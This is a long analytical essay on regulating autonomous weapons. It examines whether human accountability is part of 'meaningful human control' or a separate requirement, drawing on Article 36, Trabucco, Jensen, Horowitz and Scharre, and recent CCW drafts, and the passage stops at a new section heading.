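# Accountability and Human Control in Autonomous Weapons: One Requirement or Two?

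## What human control and accountability mean for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments, campaigners and military lawyers have argued for more than a decade about how to regulate these weapons. Most of their proposals demand that people keep control over the weapon and be accountable for what it does, but there is no agreement on how the two demands relate. Some writers treat accountability as part of control, or as a result of proper control. Others think it is a separate matter, because nobody can assign responsibility for an attack until it is over, when it is too late to change what the weapon did.

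In November 2026, the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, gave their Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

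### What makes a weapon autonomous

A loitering munition, for example, is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area for some time and then dive into a target. With many models, an operator watches a video feed, picks the target and orders the dive. A munition flown that way is remote-controlled. Other models can work alone. The operator enters an area, a time limit and a type of target, such as an air-defence battery's radar, and launches the munition. If its sensors pick up a signal that matches the stored profile, it dives. Nobody chose that particular radar, and the person who launched the munition may not have known it was there.

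Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They do so mostly where there are no civilians, and often with a human supervising. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening.

Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on borderline cases. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It expressly includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that the definition depends on the operator's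 role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the technology is. A crude device with a heat sensor can therefore qualify, while a sophisticated drone whose pilot approves every shot does not.

In September 2026, the CCW expert group reached a definition that covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari finds this wording broad because it depends on what the combination can do. In a network of sensors and launchers, one device might spot a possible target, another confirm it and a third fire, and these roles might change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to say in advance which pieces of equipment make up the weapon.

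Under any of these definitions, an autonomous weapon can still be under human control. A United Nations transcript of the expert group's 2026 discussions includes the clarification that a weapon still counts as autonomous when people set the category of target and the system determines which objects within it to attack. Setting the category is a form of control, if control means the power to influence what the weapon does, before or during its use. The deployer, usually a commander, has that power when choosing the weapon, the place, the time limit and the type of target. An operator with an abort button has it while the weapon is in use. People disagree about how much of this power is enough, and what kind is needed.

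### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

Much of the argument refers to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", in the words of the expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). So the people who use an autonomous weapon must comply with IHL, whatever the weapon can do by itself. Three IHL duties come up constantly.

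Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Some objects, such as tanks, are military by nature. Others become military objectives because of how an army uses them, and stop being so when that use ends. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops but returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC wants a rule that would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because the weapons would then be much less likely to hit something that is no longer a military objective.

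Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a lawful attack can still turn out badly.

Precautions in attack are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, so far as circumstances allow. Attackers must check that the target is what they think it is, and choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

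A pilot who drops a bomb can weigh these things until the last seconds, but the deployer of a loitering munition has to weigh most of them at launch, for a strike that may come an hour later against an object nobody has yet seen. This is why the law and the demand for control are so often discussed together. The expert group concluded in 2023 that complying with all three duties requires control, in a passage quoted by an ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General. The group's later draft would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. The ICRC reads that prohibition as an application of the older ban on indiscriminate attacks.

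### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase entered the debate in April 2013 in *Killer Robots*, a paper by Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons control. Article 36 released the paper as it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has lobbied for a ban since.

The paper was a reply to the British government. A minister had promised parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described the move from existing practice to an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The note added that this would be entirely legal, provided the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. Article 36 objected to treating proportionality as a problem for a machine to solve. It argued that nobody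 can say where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies, and that finding it takes a moral judgment. It also objected that "human control" by itself ruled out almost nothing, since a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It therefore called for "meaningful" human control.

Article 36 then listed three requirements for meaningful control, which it said were not necessarily the only ones. The first is information. The operator and the planners of an attack need to know enough about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. The second is action, meaning that a human operator must do something positive to start the attack. The third is accountability, under which the people who assess the information and carry out the attack "need to be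 accountable for the outcomes of the attack".

Meaningful human control, as Article 36 describes it, is control over individual attacks. One attack may involve several target objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to make further attacks that each require fresh consideration of the target and the context. Others soon dropped the reference to individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" was circulating without that reference, so some readers took it to mean control over the weapon system and others took it to mean control over particular functions of the weapon.

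The vagueness of "meaningful human control" did not hinder its adoption, at least at first. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) reports that other organisations and some states had adopted the phrase by 2014, and that it became a central theme of the CCW talks within another year or two. Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately open and left room for negotiation. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already warned that it might become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. The United States prefers "appropriate human judgment".

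Accountability differs from the other items on the 2013 list because it concerns what people must answer for after an attack, whereas information and positive action concern what they know and do up to that point. For that reason, Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, objects that accountability does not belong in a definition of control. Whether her objection succeeds depends partly on what "accountable" means, and people in this debate often use it interchangeably with "responsible", which itself has several meanings.

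### Five senses of "responsible"

Take the ICRC's bus again. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack troop transports along a road, and the target profile fits a bus that carried soldiers that morning. By the afternoon, when the munition strikes, the bus is back in ordinary service and full of civilians. Who is responsible? It depends which of these the questioner has in mind:

- Having caused the deaths. The commander did, and so did the technician who loaded the target profile. In this sense the munition is responsible too, much as a storm is responsible for a shipwreck.
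- Being to blame. This turns on what people knew or ought to have found out, and on what they could have done about it. A commander who ignored a report that the bus was back in service is to blame. One who made every reasonable check and had no such report may not be.
- Being legally liable. Legal rules settle this, and their results can differ from ordinary judgments of blame. A criminal conviction normally needs proof of a mental element (intent, knowledge or recklessness), while a state can owe reparation for an unlawful attack without any individual having committed a crime.
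- Being obliged to answer. The commander has to explain the attack to a superior, an investigator or a court, and that body can impose consequences if the explanation is poor. It may also accept the explanation.
- Having a task. Keeping the information about vehicles on that road up to date was somebody's job. It would have been their responsibility even if the munition had never found a target.

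Accountability, in the sense that matters most here, is the obligation to answer to someone for one's decisions and to face consequences for them. It doesn't presuppose guilt, so a commander can be fully accountable for the strike on the bus and still be cleared of any wrongdoing by the inquiry. Causing the deaths doesn't make someone accountable if no one has the standing to demand an explanation.

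Official texts switch between these senses without saying so. Article 36 uses "those responsible for assessing the information" to mean the people who have that task, and says in the same sentence that they need to be accountable for outcomes, meaning that they must answer for them. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 calls for a "responsible chain of command and control" among its measures for control, and elsewhere affirms that states and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions. A reader who takes "responsible" to mean the same thing throughout could easily conclude that control and accountability are one requirement, or that they are unrelated. The ambiguity also affects talk of a "responsibility gap", a case in which a weapon does wrongful harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. There may still be legal liability for the harm even if no one can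 fairly be blamed for it.

### Arrangements before an attack, findings after it

"Accountability" is also ambiguous about time. Before the commander launches an attack, an army may already have rules on who can approve it, a log of the approval and the munition's settings, a duty to report suspected violations, and investigators and courts with the power to act on the reports. The rules, records and bodies through which people can later be called to answer make up an accountability arrangement. For example, the GGE on LAWS draft includes a provision requiring states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and for taking appropriate action.

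A finding of responsibility is the decision, after an attack, that a particular person or state must answer for it. For example, a military court might decide that the commander must answer for the bus.

An army can keep an excellent accountability arrangement for years without a single finding, because it commits no violations or because its investigators are timid. Findings can also be made without a prior arrangement, as when states set up a tribunal after a war to judge people whose own side never meant to investigate them. A finding about the bus comes too late to change what happened to it, though it might change what other commanders do next year. The arrangement already existed when the commander made the decision, so it might have influenced it. Whether such arrangements do influence commanders is an empirical question. When Article 36 wrote that people "need to be accountable",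 it did not specify whether an arrangement is enough or whether findings must follow when things go wrong.

### Three questions in one

The dispute over whether accountability belongs to control runs together three questions, which call for different kinds of answer.

One question is whether accountability is part of what control means. This is a conceptual question, so evidence about soldiers' behaviour will not settle it. The natural test is to look for cases in which one is present without the other, such as a commander who directs a weapon precisely but will never have to answer to anybody, and ask whether the term "control", or "meaningful control", still applies. The adjective matters because a person may think that meaningful control requires accountability but plain control does not.

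Whether accountability affects what an autonomous weapon does is a causal question, and it could have an effect only through people. A commander who expects an inquiry might set a smaller search area or a shorter time limit, or decide not to use the munition. The commander might instead document the attack more carefully but carry it out unchanged. Answering the question requires evidence of how people behave when they know they will have to answer for their decisions.

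The regulatory question is whether a treaty or military directive should state human control and accountability as two requirements or one. Drafters have to consider what states will accept, what an official can check before a weapon enters service, and what happens if a state meets half of a combined requirement and claims to have met all of it. The UN drafts give control and accountability separate provisions, but drafters can separate the two for convenience without taking a view on whether they are separate in nature.

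These questions can be answered independently. A lawyer might think that accountability is not part of the concept of control but does make commanders more careful, and that a treaty should therefore require both under separate headings. A philosopher might think that control without accountability is never meaningful and still want two clauses, because weapons engineers and military prosecutors need different instructions. Someone who doubts that the prospect of an inquiry has ever changed an attack could still insist on accountability because the families of the people on the bus are owed an explanation.

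## The argument that accountability is separate from control

Lena Trabucco, a visiting scholar at the US Naval War College who specialises in artificial intelligence and international law, made this argument in *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, an article published by the Modern War Institute on 21 September 2023. The argument takes up one paragraph, and it is hard to judge without the article's main discussion, which is about the stages of a weapon's life at which people can control it.

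### The Reaper scenario

The article opens with an imaginary strike. An MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, carries AI that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle in a remote area. The software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, alerts the operators and prompts them to authorise a strike. With three seconds of good strike conditions left, the operator is still deciding whether to approve it. The drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants.

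Trabucco expects the public to ask whether the operator had meaningful human control, which she thinks is the wrong question. Developers designed the drone, and a campaign planner brought it into this theatre and authorised it to strike in remote areas. The drone also treated the operator's silence as permission, which supports her view, though she doesn't dwell on it. Unless the software malfunctioned, somebody had chosen that default well before the mission, and a drone with the opposite default would have let the vehicle go. Whoever chose it had more influence over the outcome than the operator, who had only fifteen seconds to think.

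### Control across the life cycle

Trabucco divides the life of an autonomous weapon into three stages. During design and development, engineers choose the type of system and build the software architecture that limits what it can do. They also have to prepare the weapon for conditions nobody foresaw. During operational planning, planners mainly decide whether to use the weapon in a given environment. A weapon that would endanger many civilians in a city may endanger very few at sea, in a desert or in a forest. Planners also weigh how much risk to accept for their own troops.

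The last stage is tactical planning and engagement, where most people look for control. An operator who must approve every attack has some control, but Trabucco thinks requiring approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon, which is to do certain things faster and more accurately than people can. An operator who only supervises may be unable to keep up with the machine, particularly when watching several, or may lose concentration while a single machine waits for hours. Operators may also respond differently to a display that gives a 95 per cent chance that a target is an enemy than to one that gives a 5 per cent chance that it isn't, although the two figures are equivalent.

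The 2023 article doesn't say that control resides in any one stage, or that the three stages together amount to meaningful control. Trabucco later wrote a three-part series for the journal *International Law Studies*, examining who decides what at each stage and how those decisions affect the weapon's performance. Her summary of the series, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, is firmer: "Human control, therefore, starts with the code." Commanders exercise control by testing weapons, training units, setting the limits of a mission and writing rules of engagement. Operators guide, observe and terminate, but in some ways they have the least control. If the interface hides uncertainty or restricts the override, their intervention can be "more symbolic than substantive".

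Tim McFarland had gone further on the ICRC's blog, in *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a personal contribution and not an ICRC position. People write the software that runs the weapon, so in his view the software is itself a means of human control, even if nobody can watch or intervene during the attack. An army that chooses an autonomous weapon chooses a decision process that people specified earlier over a decision that someone makes during the attack. Taken alone, this view would put every working weapon under human control and so make the idea of human control empty, a problem Article 36 had complained of in 2013. McFarland avoids that result by setting a demanding test for *meaningful* control, which requires people to take whatever measures, human or technical, will keep the operation within the commander's intent and every legal and ethical constraint.

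### The argument in steps

Trabucco objects to all three items in Article 36's definition (information, positive action and accountability), but on different grounds. She finds the demand for information redundant, because the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to inform themselves. Positive action does count as control, but at the cost of the weapon's advantages. Her complaint about accountability is that it isn't control at all, since it "does not factor into the performance of the autonomous system". Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

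1. Human control is meaningful only if it has an effect on the system's behaviour.
2. Responsibility becomes relevant only after an attack, or when the machine has failed.
3. Nothing that happens after an attack can affect how the system behaved during it.
4. So responsibility has no effect on the system's behaviour.
5. So accountability is not part of meaningful human control.

Trabucco states premises 1 and 2 and the conclusion, and reasonably takes premise 3 for granted. She argues that accountability belongs outside the requirement of human control, but she does not dismiss it. In the same paragraph, she calls a regime of responsibility "vital" and notes that others have asked for one too.

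Premise 1 needs a small change, because control depends on the power to affect a system's behaviour, whether or not anyone uses that power. An operator who watches a faultless attack without pressing the abort button has no effect on the weapon, yet most people would say the operator had some control over it, because the button would have worked. Accountability still does not count as control under the revised premise, since an investigator has no power over an attack that has already ended.

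A larger difficulty is that premise 1 is about control as a whole, while the conclusion is about one ingredient of it. An ingredient can belong in a standard even if it has no effect by itself. An operator who knows everything about the target area but does nothing has not changed what the weapon does. Information still seems to belong in a definition of meaningful control, because an operator who acts in ignorance controls the weapon only in a weak sense. A defender of Article 36 could claim that accountability works the same way, as a condition on who is acting and how. To rule this out, Trabucco would have to say that every ingredient must separately affect the system's behaviour, and she gives no reason to think so.

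### What comes after an attack

Premise 2 is true of findings of responsibility, but not of the arrangements that make those findings possible. Trabucco herself says Article 36 wants "a clear pathway of responsibility", and a pathway must exist before anyone can follow it.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 understood accountability in both of these senses. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, quotes a 2016 paper in which Moyes and Heather Roff call accountability "an ex post process to locate responsibility or liability with human agents". They add that it creates expectations that can guide people's behaviour. So Trabucco's premise holds for only one of the two parts of accountability that Moyes and Roff describe.

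If premise 2 is false for accountability arrangements, step 4 has no support. Step 4 could still be true if the arrangements make no difference to what commanders do.

Whether accountability comes "after" also depends on which attack is meant. Jensen cites the lawyer Laura Dickinson on administrative accountability, meaning the inquiries, sanctions and reforms a military can use to respond to a possible violation without a criminal trial. If an inquiry into the bus strike leads the army to change its procedures, the change comes after that strike and before the next one.

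### What counts as the system

"The system's behaviour" might mean the behaviour of the machine from the moment someone activates it. Or it might mean the behaviour of the machine together with its crew and the commanders who decide where it goes. Step 4 depends heavily on the choice:

| | Effect on the machine after activation | Effect on the machine with its crew and commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of responsibility | None | None on the attack in question, but possibly some on later attacks |
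| Accountability arrangement | None directly, though it may have influenced the settings | Possible, if people decide differently because of it |

The argument is strongest if "the system" means only the machine. A circling munition compares signals with a profile in the same way whether or not its commander fears an inquiry. But Trabucco can't consistently define the system so narrowly. Changing the display from "95 per cent" to "5 per cent" affects the operator's response but not the machine's calculation. Nor does the software need to change when a planner sends the weapon to a desert instead of a city. She regards both decisions as relevant to control, which makes sense only if the system whose behaviour counts includes people.

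Merel Ekelhof's work suggests that the wider reading fits even older weapons. In a post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound with GPS-guided bombs at night, through thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have approved the target, and others have estimated the civilian harm and recommended the bombs. The aircraft's computer holds the coordinates and suggests when to release. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. Ekelhof concludes that it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control, and better to ask how the military organisation ensures control over its targeting decisions. She calls such control "distributed control".

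An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defines human control even more broadly, as "the set of structures humans create to manage the conduct of war". Accountability arrangements are among those structures, so on this definition they are part of control and Trabucco's conclusion is false. But the definition also covers pay scales, promotion boards and nearly everything else an army does to run itself, so it is little help to an official who has to decide whether a particular weapon is under adequate control.

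### Why someone might still want them apart

Accountability and control can be separated for better reasons than the premises Trabucco gives. One is that people can test control before they use a weapon. Engineers can show a classifier thousands of recorded images and count its mistakes, check that an abort command arrives in time, and confirm that the weapon stays inside its boundary. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Jensen describes follow-up reviews for weapons that adapt or learn on the battlefield, and Buchan (2026) argues that these reviews can also help show commanders how to use AI lawfully. Trabucco concedes in Just Security that no testing programme can predict everything, least of all against an enemy who adapts. Still, no one can test whether a court will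 assign responsibility fairly for a strike that hasn't happened. The contrast is weaker for the arrangements that support accountability than for a court's findings, because an inspector can check that a weapon's log records what it should.

Suppose a munition's classifier mistakes a civilian vehicle for a troop transport 2 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other. If fifty civilian vehicles pass through the search area, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the commander shrinks the area so that only ten pass through, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Better training data might reduce the 2 per cent error rate. But two armies with the same classifier, settings and traffic run the same risk, even if one prosecutes every mistake and the other has never held an inquiry.

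Some writers would judge autonomous weapons mainly by this sort of result. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller compare how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with IHL. According to a critical reply, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Heller also answers worries about a responsibility gap by comparing the weapons' mistakes with human ones.

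The most practical worry is that naming someone to blame could become a substitute for making the weapon safe. If accountability counts towards meaningful control, a defence ministry might make up for poor test results by having a colonel sign for the weapon, even if the colonel cannot predict what it will do. The signature would not protect the people in the search area, and it might discourage anyone from asking the designers harder questions. The Reaper's operator would be easy to blame in this way, because the operator failed to answer a request on the screen and six people died. An inquiry that stopped there would leave the default setting in place on every other Reaper. If the requirements were separate, the ministry would have to show that the weapon was controllable, regardless of who was accountable for it.

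McFarland makes a similar proposal about other values. People have argued for human involvement on the grounds that autonomous attacks offend human dignity or the public conscience, or that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers stay at home. If those arguments are persuasive, he suggests, human involvement could become "a standalone requirement", separate from questions about control. This would make objections clearer, because a person could accept that a weapon is well controlled and still object to its use.

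### Does the law require human control?

People who argue for separation often also make a claim about what IHL requires. Trabucco writes that the law of armed conflict "does not explicitly require human control". It requires weapons and their use to comply with existing obligations. She sees little reason to think that the law also demands meaningful human control over a weapon that has passed a legal review.

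Jensen defends the same claim at length in *Autonomy and Precautions*, which examines Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty's main rule on precautions. Article 57 requires attackers to verify targets, limit civilian harm and call off unlawful attacks. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Jensen reads these provisions as requiring an analysis, but not requiring a human to perform it. A weapon that couldn't suspend an attack when the facts changed would not meet these requirements because it lacked that ability, but a future machine might meet them. He thinks the legal standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the best that is humanly possible.

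He finds support in a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department. Ney said the treaties do not seek to enhance human control "as such". He argued that control can be a useful means of applying distinction, proportionality and precautions, but should not be an end in itself.

Jensen's companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), concludes that the law didn't require a human to decide to select and engage each target, because states had reached no consensus that it did. This was contestable even then, since Greece and Germany held that the law does require a degree of human control, and the ICRC read the same rules as demanding context-specific judgments from the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* likewise maintains that IHL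 "fundamentally depends on human judgment", and that this makes it possible to hold individuals or states liable.

The diplomatic position has also moved since 2020. In 2023 the CCW expert group concluded that compliance requires control. In April 2026 the group's chair put forward a text stating that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for legal compliance, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). This makes it harder to argue from the silence of states. But a text that calls control necessary *for compliance* treats it as a means, much as Ney did. Ney and the chair's text seem to differ on whether some other means, such as a machine that reliably applies the rules, could ever replace control.

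Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that the duty to verify a target attaches to the actual person or object that the weapon selects. Nobody can therefore fully discharge the duty when activating the weapon. The commander who sent the munition along the road could check that troop transports were using the road, but could not verify that the bus was one of them, because the weapon had not yet selected the bus. Either a person stays involved until a target appears, or the machine carries out part of the verification. Jensen would accept the second option if the machine did it well enough, but someone who thinks that the judgment must be human would not.

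Even if Jensen is right about the law, that gives only limited support to the argument about accountability. Under a rule that requires lawful results, control is a means to those results, but the treaty text doesn't settle whether accountability is part of that means.

Jensen himself relies on accountability. Critics say that nobody can answer for the decisions of an autonomous weapon. Jensen replies that there is no accountability gap, because Article 57 binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which he takes to cover commanders at every level as well as the people who research, produce, review and approve the weapon. Including commanders is reasonable, but including researchers is harder to justify, since the negotiating records he cites are about whether the phrase put too heavy a burden on junior officers. Owing a duty under Article 57 is also far from enough for a criminal conviction.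 Still, his list of the people who must answer for a weapon is close to Trabucco's list of the people who control it.

### When liability reaches the designers

This overlap leads to an objection based on Trabucco's own account. She counts designers' choices as a form of control because they shape the weapon's behaviour. Those choices may depend partly on what will happen to the designers if the weapon kills the wrong people. A manufacturer that had to pay compensation whenever its classifier mistook a bus for a troop transport might buy more images of buses, or program the munition to hold fire when the match is doubtful. The error rate could fall from 2 per cent to 1. The prospect of punishment can make a difference while the makers are still working on the classifier, although a finished classifier makes the same mistakes whoever may be punished.

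The same goes for the Reaper. A design team that expects to explain its choices to an investigator has a reason to hesitate before letting the drone fire when the operator hasn't answered. If anything that affects the system's behaviour counts as control, then the default counts, and liability that changes the default seems to count too. Trabucco avoided this problem in 2023 by treating responsibility as something that arises after an attack, but her life-cycle account directs attention to decisions that people make years before one. In Just Security she moves from control to responsibility in consecutive sentences, saying that human control is distributed across the life cycle and then that "No single actor bears all responsibility."

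Her defenders have a good reply, which is that something can improve control without being a form of control. Better pay may attract better engineers, who build a more accurate classifier, but we wouldn't count salaries as a control on the weapon. Training may help an operator notice a bus sooner, but the operator controls the munition by commanding it to abort. Liability likewise affects the weapon only through the decisions of engineers and commanders. Trabucco's list already includes those decisions, so adding the liability that prompted them would count the same influence twice.

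Training is an awkward example for Trabucco because she lists testing and training among the ways commanders exercise control. Saying that liability works indirectly does not separate it from control either, because a designer's choice of display also works indirectly, through an operator the designer may never meet. If indirect influence does not count as control, much of the life-cycle account must be rejected too.

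A better distinction is between deciding what a weapon will do and giving someone a reason to decide well. The engineer who programs the drone to hold fire and the planner who confines it to the desert each decide part of its behaviour. A legislator who makes the manufacturer liable does not, because the manufacturer may respond by improving the software, buying insurance or hiring better lawyers. Training can do either. A commander who drills operators to abort whenever they see a bus is deciding how the crew and weapon will behave together, whereas a general course on the laws of war leaves that decision to the people who take it. The same official body can also do both. A review board controls a weapon when it refuses to let it into service, and may later require the engineers to account for their test results.

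This way of drawing the line keeps accountability separate from control, as Trabucco wanted, but for a different reason. She said that responsibility has no effect on how the system performs. According to the reply, it may have a large effect, but not every such effect is control. The reply concerns control in the plain causal sense and leaves open whether control without accountability deserves to be called meaningful.

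## Views on which control must include accountability

In 2013 Article 36 listed accountability among its requirements for meaningful human control, but it did not explain why until 2016. Other writers have since included accountability on different grounds. Some treat it as one of the jobs of the person in control. Others build it into the definition of meaningful control, using a philosophical theory about when people are responsible for their actions.

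### Accountability as a component

Article 36 (2016) names four "key elements" of human control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- "accountability to a certain standard"

Technology is new to the list. In 2013, accountability applied to those who assess the information and carry out the attack. Article 36 now extends it to the organisations that make and maintain the weapon and those that supply information about the target area. In the case of the bus, this would include whoever built the target profile and whoever reported that troops were using the road. Article 36 expects most investigations to start with the decision to activate the weapon, even if the fault turns out to lie elsewhere.

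Article 36 is less clear about how the four elements combine. It writes that they "cumulatively contribute" to human control, which could suggest that strong accountability can make up for unreliable technology. But it also wants each element tested separately for sufficiency. If the colonel signs for a weapon without being able to predict what it will do, the signature might satisfy the accountability test, but the weapon would still fail on predictability. So as long as the elements are judged separately, a defence ministry can't use accountability to excuse poor test results.

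A briefing paper by Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Heather Roff, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, makes the fuller argument for including accountability. It was written for the same CCW meeting in April 2016. Moyes and Roff call accountability an "ex post process" that also guides behaviour in advance. They want it to "condition the socio-technical system", meaning the weapon together with the people and organisations around it, by making people understand that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do. They also say that an army must share out responsibility equitably, and that its sanctions must fit both the wrongdoing and the harm. An army that always punished the most junior operator would not meet these standards.

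Roff and Moyes divide control into three layers, which apply before, during and after hostilities. Before a war, engineers design the munition, and the armed forces decide where it may be used and train people to use it. For each attack during the war, a commander weighs what the munition is likely to do in that place against the risks. A general's approval of the whole campaign isn't enough. The layer after hostilities is accountability, which Roff and Moyes argue is needed because the earlier mechanisms sometimes fail. They also think each layer shapes the others.

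That is a good reason to have accountability, but a weaker one for calling it control. Drivers need insurance because brakes sometimes fail, but that doesn't make insurance part of the brakes. Roff and Moyes also shift their wording. They introduce their list as things by which human control is "enhanced", then call the same things key elements of control, and later describe accountability measures as necessary features of "a system of human control and law". But something can enhance control without being part of it, as the example of engineers' salaries showed.

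The argument that control must include accountability works better for a defence ministry than for a commander. A commander controls a munition by choosing its settings, and a later inquiry adds nothing to that power. A ministry has to control its commanders as well as its munitions, and one ordinary way to control people is to make them answer for what they do. Accountability is therefore a plausible component of an institution's control over its forces. It doesn't follow that it is a component of the commander's control over the weapon, which is what most people picture when they hear "human control".

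Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turns the four elements into questions for the officials who review new weapons. Reviewers should ask whether civilian objects could fit the target profile, whether a commander can limit the area and time enough to judge what the weapon might do there, and whether the commander can switch it off after activation. On accountability, the paper says they should make sure that the weapon and its operating procedures allow for command responsibility, the doctrine under which commanders answer for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. They should also look for procedures that make somebody accountable for the weapon's technical performance. Officials can answer these questions about accountability arrangements before the weapon enters service.

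The 2017 paper also defines control in a way that fits the list badly. Article 36 describes control as the means by which a person's judgement reaches the machine and shapes what it does. A search boundary and an abort command both convey a commander's judgement to the munition. An investigation procedure may improve that judgement, but it doesn't convey it to the munition.

Article 36 has since focused more on designing a treaty. Article 36 (2019) outlined a structure that would first bring a broad range of systems under regulation. Article 36's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) calls for a ban on systems that target people directly, along with prohibitions and positive obligations that would together ensure meaningful human control. In a briefing note on the expert group's draft, Article 36 (2025) still lists "informed and adequate moral and legal assessments and responsibility"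 as one of the core elements of rules on meaningful control. "Responsibility" here might mean the task of making the assessments or the obligation to answer for them.

Other campaigners describe the relation between control and accountability differently. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, presents accountability as something a control requirement would promote. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the CCW expert group in March, goes further and maintains that accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control. Article 36 is a founding member of that campaign, yet the statement makes accountability depend on control.

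### A reason for control, but not a component

The difference between wanting control for the sake of accountability and counting accountability as part of control is easiest to see in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Horowitz and Scharre identify three concerns behind the demand for meaningful human control: that there might be an accountability gap, which they call "chief among the motivations", that people might no longer be morally responsible for killing, and that a malfunctioning weapon might do great damage. To illustrate the accountability gap, they imagine a weapon that complies with the law when it works properly, then malfunctions and strikes the wrong targets. People built, tested and deployed it, but nobody chose those targets. As a real example they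 cite the US Patriot air-defence system, which mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, early in the Iraq war, and killed the pilots.

Horowitz and Scharre define meaningful human control by three "essential components": operators make informed and conscious decisions about using weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control. Accountability is not one of the three. Horowitz and Scharre quote Article 36's 2013 list in full, including accountability, but the theme they take from it is informed action.

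Horowitz and Scharre leave accountability out because they think it follows from the rest. They regard a fighter pilot as being in control even when the pilot fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see, relies entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target, and has a computer guide the missile. The pilot uses that information, together with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, to judge whether the shot is lawful. They contrast this with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. The pilot is responsible for the decision "and therefore accountable" for it.

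That "therefore" is too quick, because being informed only makes the pilot someone a superior could fairly question. Whether anyone does so depends on logs, reporting duties and investigators, none of which are among the three components. In a shorter version for Just Security, Horowitz and Scharre are more careful, writing that the components "could provide a basis upon which to design accountability standards", which means the standards would still have to be designed. So their definition ensures that people can fairly be held accountable for an attack, but Article 36 also wants someone to be in place to hold them accountable.

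### One of three jobs for the human

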